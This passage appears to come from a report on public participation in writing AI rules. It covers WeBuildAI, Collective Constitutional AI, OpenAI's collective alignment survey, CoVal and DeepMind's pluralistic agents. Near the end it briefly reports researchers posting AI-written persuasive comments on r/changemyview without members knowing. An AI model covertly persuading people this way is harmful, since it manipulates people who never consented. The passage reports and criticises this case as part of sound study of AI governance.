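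Ranking accepted reports also requires developers to judge which failures matter most, which limited staff time cannot explain. Of the four practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed, one started with the most frequent failures, another with the most severe, and a third with privacy and fairness problems, however rare. Some practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study would prioritise reports that surprised other users, and one explained that such faults might attract media attention. Deng and colleagues object that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people harmed.

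Outsiders could judge these choices better if they could see which reports developers reject. McGregor and colleagues suggest a public list of successful reports, and perhaps unsuccessful ones, partly to show participants what a good report looks like. If the list also gave the reason for each rejection, researchers could check whether the reports rejected as unclear or insignificant came mostly from the same groups of people.

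## What changes when participants help write a system's rules

When people report faults in a finished chatbot, its developer still decides what counts as a fault. A few projects have involved people earlier, by having them help write the rules a system follows. Three well-known examples come from a food donation service in Pittsburgh, from Anthropic and from OpenAI.

### Models that vote on food donations

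412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff choose which organisation gets each donation. Choosing the nearest one saves the volunteer time, but one further away may serve poorer people or have waited longer.

For the WeBuildAI project, published in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues invited donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the donation service's staff to design an algorithm for choosing who receives each donation. The researchers selected the factors it would consider, such as travel time, local poverty and the time since the last donation. Each participant then chose repeatedly between two imaginary recipients, and the researchers used these choices to train a model of that person's priorities. Participants could also write their priorities as explicit rules, then pick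 whichever model represented them better. Nobody edited one person's priorities to fit anyone else's.

When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Participants also helped decide how much weight each group's votes should carry, giving the most to the service's staff and the least to donors. The system recommends the highest-ranked recipients, and a member of staff makes the final choice.

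Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, cite WeBuildAI as an exemplary case of deep participation and report that its system outperformed the food donation service's past allocations. When Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of earlier donations, they found that it would have sent more food to poorer areas without making the trips much longer.

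That test compares the system with staff working without it, not with an algorithm that engineers designed alone, which might also have sent more food to poorer areas if it had included poverty as a factor. A test on old records also can't show whether staff would follow the recommendations, or use the system at all, on a busy day.

Participants felt that the process made the algorithm fairer. But they had spent several sessions building it, and there was no comparison group of people who had received a finished system. The four groups also did not include the people who eat the food, so recipient organisations had to speak for them.

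### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on public input into technology, tried something similar with a chatbot. They used Constitutional AI, in which a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle. These choices replace some of the human ratings used in ordinary RLHF.

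*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults wrote their own constitution. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. The team screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because an earlier trial without that filter had produced poor data.

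Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. The team supplied 21 statements to start the process, including seven taken directly from Anthropic's principles. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults, and anything irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. They rewrote statements where they could, turning "Never sexually harass", for example, into a full sentence about how the AI should treat users. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the chatbot could not report anything. A participant might still have meant it as a view about what AI systems should do, and the question became practical once companies built agents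 that can send messages.

Polis sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one almost twice as large as the other. The team then ranked each statement by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the share of each group that agrees:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose everyone in the larger group supports a statement, but only 70% of the smaller group does. About 89% of all voters agree with it, and its consensus is 0.70. A second statement has 86% support in both groups, so it is slightly less popular overall, but its consensus is 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement gets in. Like the scoring rule in Community Notes, this measure protects the smaller of two large groups, but it does little for a minority scattered across both.

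The cut-off came from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in it and took the public's highest-ranked statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two constitutions to be of similar length, partly so that training would work without changes. They then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging kept ideas from gaining weight through repetition, so a principle that many people had proposed independently counted no more than one that a single person had proposed.

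About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, on accessibility for people with disabilities, and on what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

### The public model and the company model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Theirs is the cleanest comparison of the three projects, although both models are now long out of date.

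| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, by human raters' choices | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harm, by human raters' choices | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

The paper labels the harm score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, which makes the result hard to interpret. If a higher score is better, as it is for helpfulness, raters preferred the company's model. The gap is small either way, since a 22-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 53% of comparisons.

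The bias test uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype instead. The public model did better than the company's model on every dimension, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. Its caution may also have helped, since it declined to give political opinions more often than the company's model did, and models that decline to guess will tend to do well on this kind of test.

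The two models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the company's model refused to answer. Two of the researchers had written prompts like this one to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often ordinary users would notice any.

This comparison shows that changing the constitution changed the model, but not that public participation was necessary. Anthropic's staff could have written the same sentences about accessibility and would have got the same model. The case for asking the public is that the staff had not written them. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles and did not report whether the 1,002 participants liked the result.

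*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly voted principles in its later models, the one on respect for disability rights. The company's current rules are in *Claude’s Constitution*, which credits many people "at Anthropic and beyond", as well as several Claude models, with contributing to the document, though that is not the same as voting on it.

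### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. The company earlier funded outside experiments in collective decision-making through a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey whose results went to the staff who revise the rules.

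About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, around a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. OpenAI gave each person between 5 and 20 invented chatbot requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each request. Participants ranked the answers, gave reasons, rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer and could add their own. They did not read or vote on the Model Spec.

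To find out where the public disagreed with the rules, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. That figure depends on how one model applied the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. The figure may therefore overstate how well the rules match what people want. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

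OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the rankings, drafted changes and tested whether they made the ranker agree more with the public. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants wanted the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It did not show participants the final wording, so it could not confirm that it had understood them.

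| Subject | What many participants wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted: allowed whatever the topic, politician or party, unless it exploits people's characteristics to manipulate them |
| Political content tailored to particular people | More of it | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
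| Erotica for consenting adults | Permission | Deferred, pending research and safeguards |

Two summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report these outcomes. The old wording had already allowed "general persuasive political content", so the adopted change mainly removed an ambiguity. OpenAI deferred allowing erotica, although it had previously said it intended to. On both subjects where participants wanted a substantially more permissive rule, OpenAI kept its existing one, at least for now.

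A reasonable argument for refusing tailored political content is that a participant who sees one persuasive message for one voter may find it harmless, and can't see what would happen if a campaign sent ten million. But OpenAI designed the survey that way. It could have explained the risk and asked again, which would have shown whether participants disagreed with the company or hadn't considered the danger.

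OpenAI published its reasons, whereas surviving accounts don't show that most of Detroit's council members did. It also warned that changes were less likely the higher a rule stood in the Model Spec's order of authority, so people had the least influence over the rules that matter most. The company published no test of whether the survey changed how its models behaved. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that attempts to make alignment more democratic "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted", although major companies have explored them. OpenAI clarified one rule and Anthropic added one principle, which gives little reason to disagree.

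### Successors in 2026

OpenAI returned to the same survey in January. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the criteria participants had written or rated to describe what people wanted from each answer. AI classifiers first removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, leaving about 15,000 across 986 requests. The team published this full set and a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request.

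The shorter version can leave out disagreement among participants. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to stick to economics and avoid moral or religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or point out patriarchal power. The shorter version has four criteria: a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality. The last goes against what the participants who wanted only economics had asked for, and a reader would not know that they had objected. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

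OpenAI's team then asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons, so they reflect the group's preferences better than an individual's. The team presents the scores as a way to diagnose how models behave, and does not treat a higher score as always better.

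OpenAI's staff still decide what its rules say. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves it. The company says public feedback from surveys, forms and published criticism has led to many changes since 2024.

Anthropic's largest recent exercise was a consultation. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear. That is about 80 times as many people as helped write the 2023 constitution, but the users in the consultation did not vote on principles.

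Google DeepMind has tested a different approach, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues on that person's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, first tried it in 1,000 discussions where agents representing invented people had to write a policy on swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed.

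The researchers therefore switched to a task that forces people to choose, which was dividing a budget between four priorities in AI safety. They measured a person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 but gets an even split of 25 each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. These add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

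In 5,947 simulated discussions, people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. If members of the public brought their own agents to a real discussion, those with better models and pushier instructions could gain an advantage that others might not notice.

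Finally, 746 people tried three ways of setting such a budget. In the first, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent represented them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. On a scale where the single model's average satisfaction score is 0 and direct discussion's is 100, representation by an agent scored 68. On the equivalent scale for fairness, it scored 82. Google DeepMind's team recommends using agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

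### Effects on decisions and on perceived fairness

A process can feel fair to participants and it can change the system, but either can happen without the other. The four projects that involved writing a rule or policy measured these effects unevenly.

| Project | Evidence of a different decision or behaviour | Evidence on satisfaction or fairness |
|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | More food to poorer areas than under staff's past choices, in a test on old records | Participants thought the process fairer; no comparison group |
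| Collective Constitutional AI | Lower bias than a model trained on the company's principles | None reported from participants |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | A clarified rule; no comparison of models before and after | None reported from participants |
| Google DeepMind's agents | Agents moved simulated budgets towards the preferences they represented | People rated agents above a single AI model and below direct discussion |

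Only Google DeepMind's experiment compared people's reactions to different processes. Its participants were dividing an imaginary budget, so their ratings cannot show how they would feel if a company asked for their views and then refused to act on them, as OpenAI did on tailored political content. *The Right to AI* suggests that people trust AI tools more when they understand how and why the tools use certain data, but warns that people may tire of taking part if repeated consultations produce no results.

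A developer could therefore gain trust from a first consultation and lose it by the third. To test this, researchers would need to follow participants after they learn what happened to their proposals, and compare them with people who were never consulted. They would also need to compare rules from the public with rules that a similar number of staff wrote under the same conditions. None of the four projects made this second comparison, so their results can't separate the benefit of involving affected people from the benefit of reconsidering the rules.

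How much agreement a project finds also depends on what participants are asked. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. On the typical statement, the share who agreed exceeded the share who disagreed by about 75 percentage points. But almost everyone can support honesty and respect in general. When OpenAI's participants judged particular answers, they clearly disagreed over politics and sex. Google DeepMind's simulated agents agreed on a written policy at once, and had something to argue about only when advancing one priority set back another. Huang and colleagues accept that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

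### Unknown uses and distant users

The food donation service had one decision to make, and four groups had an obvious interest in it. A general-purpose chatbot, by contrast, may help with legal letters, school essays and medical worries, for users in countries its developer has never studied. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that such models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a system meant to suit almost every purpose.

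Participants in an ordinary project can say what could go wrong because they know who will use the system and for what, but for a general-purpose model they would have to imagine uses that don't exist yet. It is also unclear whom to invite. A group that makes up 0.5% of the US population would have about five members in a representative sample of 1,002, and the model would also reach people in other countries, who would not be represented at all. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the 2023 experiment as a step towards more democratic alignment, but points out that principles chosen by most participants would also govern those who disagreed.

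Suresh and colleagues add that large technology companies build most of these models and are not accountable to any particular community. Participants may influence a list of principles but have no say in whether the company builds the model, what data it uses or where it sells the result. The process of training a model on the principles is also complicated, so participants cannot easily see what difference they made.

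Public input can have an effect despite this ceiling. The 2023 experiment measurably changed a general-purpose model, and the principle that survived concerned a minority, people with disabilities. But it survived because most participants were willing to support it, not because people with disabilities had the power to insist on it themselves.

### Rules for a particular field

Suresh and colleagues propose moving participation closer to actual uses. They want a "subfloor" of shared tools, standards and governance for one field, such as reproductive health, built on top of the general-purpose "foundation" model. Applications, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility, would form the "surface". Patients and clinicians could work out the likely harms for the whole field once, and each new application could build on their work.

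This would make it much easier to decide whom to invite and what to ask, but the people who govern the subfloor would still depend on whoever owns the foundation. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that an adapted model inherits the original's limitations, including its biases. OpenAI's Model Spec also lets developers and users change defaults such as tone and format, but not its hard safety rules. A health group could make a chatbot's advice plainer or warmer, but it would have to persuade OpenAI to change a hard rule that it thought harmed patients.

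Smaller groups can also test a rule before they recommend it. *PolicyPad* (2025) describes a tool that lets experts in a field draft a policy together and immediately see how a model behaves under it. The experts easily spotted problems, such as the model deciding for a user whether a risk was worth taking, and could revise the policy and try again. Participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI projects could not test their proposals this way. The PolicyPad experts rarely challenged one another, however. A group may agree on a draft because the draft is good or because members are being polite. Collecting each member's opinion separately first could help an organiser tell which.

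### Online communities as test sites

Zent and colleagues propose working with groups that already make and debate their own rules. They define an online community as people who gather around a shared identity and a set of norms. This includes the members of OpenAI's developer forum but excludes most crowd workers and ChatGPT's users as a whole. They suggest that such communities become "collaborative testbeds", in which members help design, test and run AI systems where they will use them.

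One argument for having a community help write a system's rules is that one-off surveys have weaknesses. People judge an isolated example differently from a case that affects a group they belong to. Their standards also change as they see more of what a system does, so a preference recorded at the start may later be out of date. A community can revisit its decisions when that happens, and its members have practice in settling disputes. Wikipedia's editors have already worked this way, selecting data, building models and checking output for software that rates the quality of edits and articles.

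Developers could also start with a community's written rules and past discussions, which would spare members from answering the same questions again. Zent and colleagues regard these records as legitimate stand-ins for consultation because the community produced them, but using them is still a form of proxy participation. Written rules may mostly reflect the views of moderators and the most active members, and newcomers who left because of those rules will be missing from the discussions in which members defended them.

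A community's systems also affect people outside it. Software that helps editors remove bad changes from Wikipedia affects Wikipedia's readers and the people it has articles about, few of whom edit it. Zent and colleagues argue for an approach but do not test it, so it is not yet known whether a major developer would accept a community's decision against a model the developer wanted to release.

Such a test can go badly when members have no say, as in an experiment that Zent and colleagues cite on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Researchers posted AI-written comments there, and members learned of the experiment only after it had ended. In a collaborative testbed, the researchers would have had to ask members first and accept a refusal.
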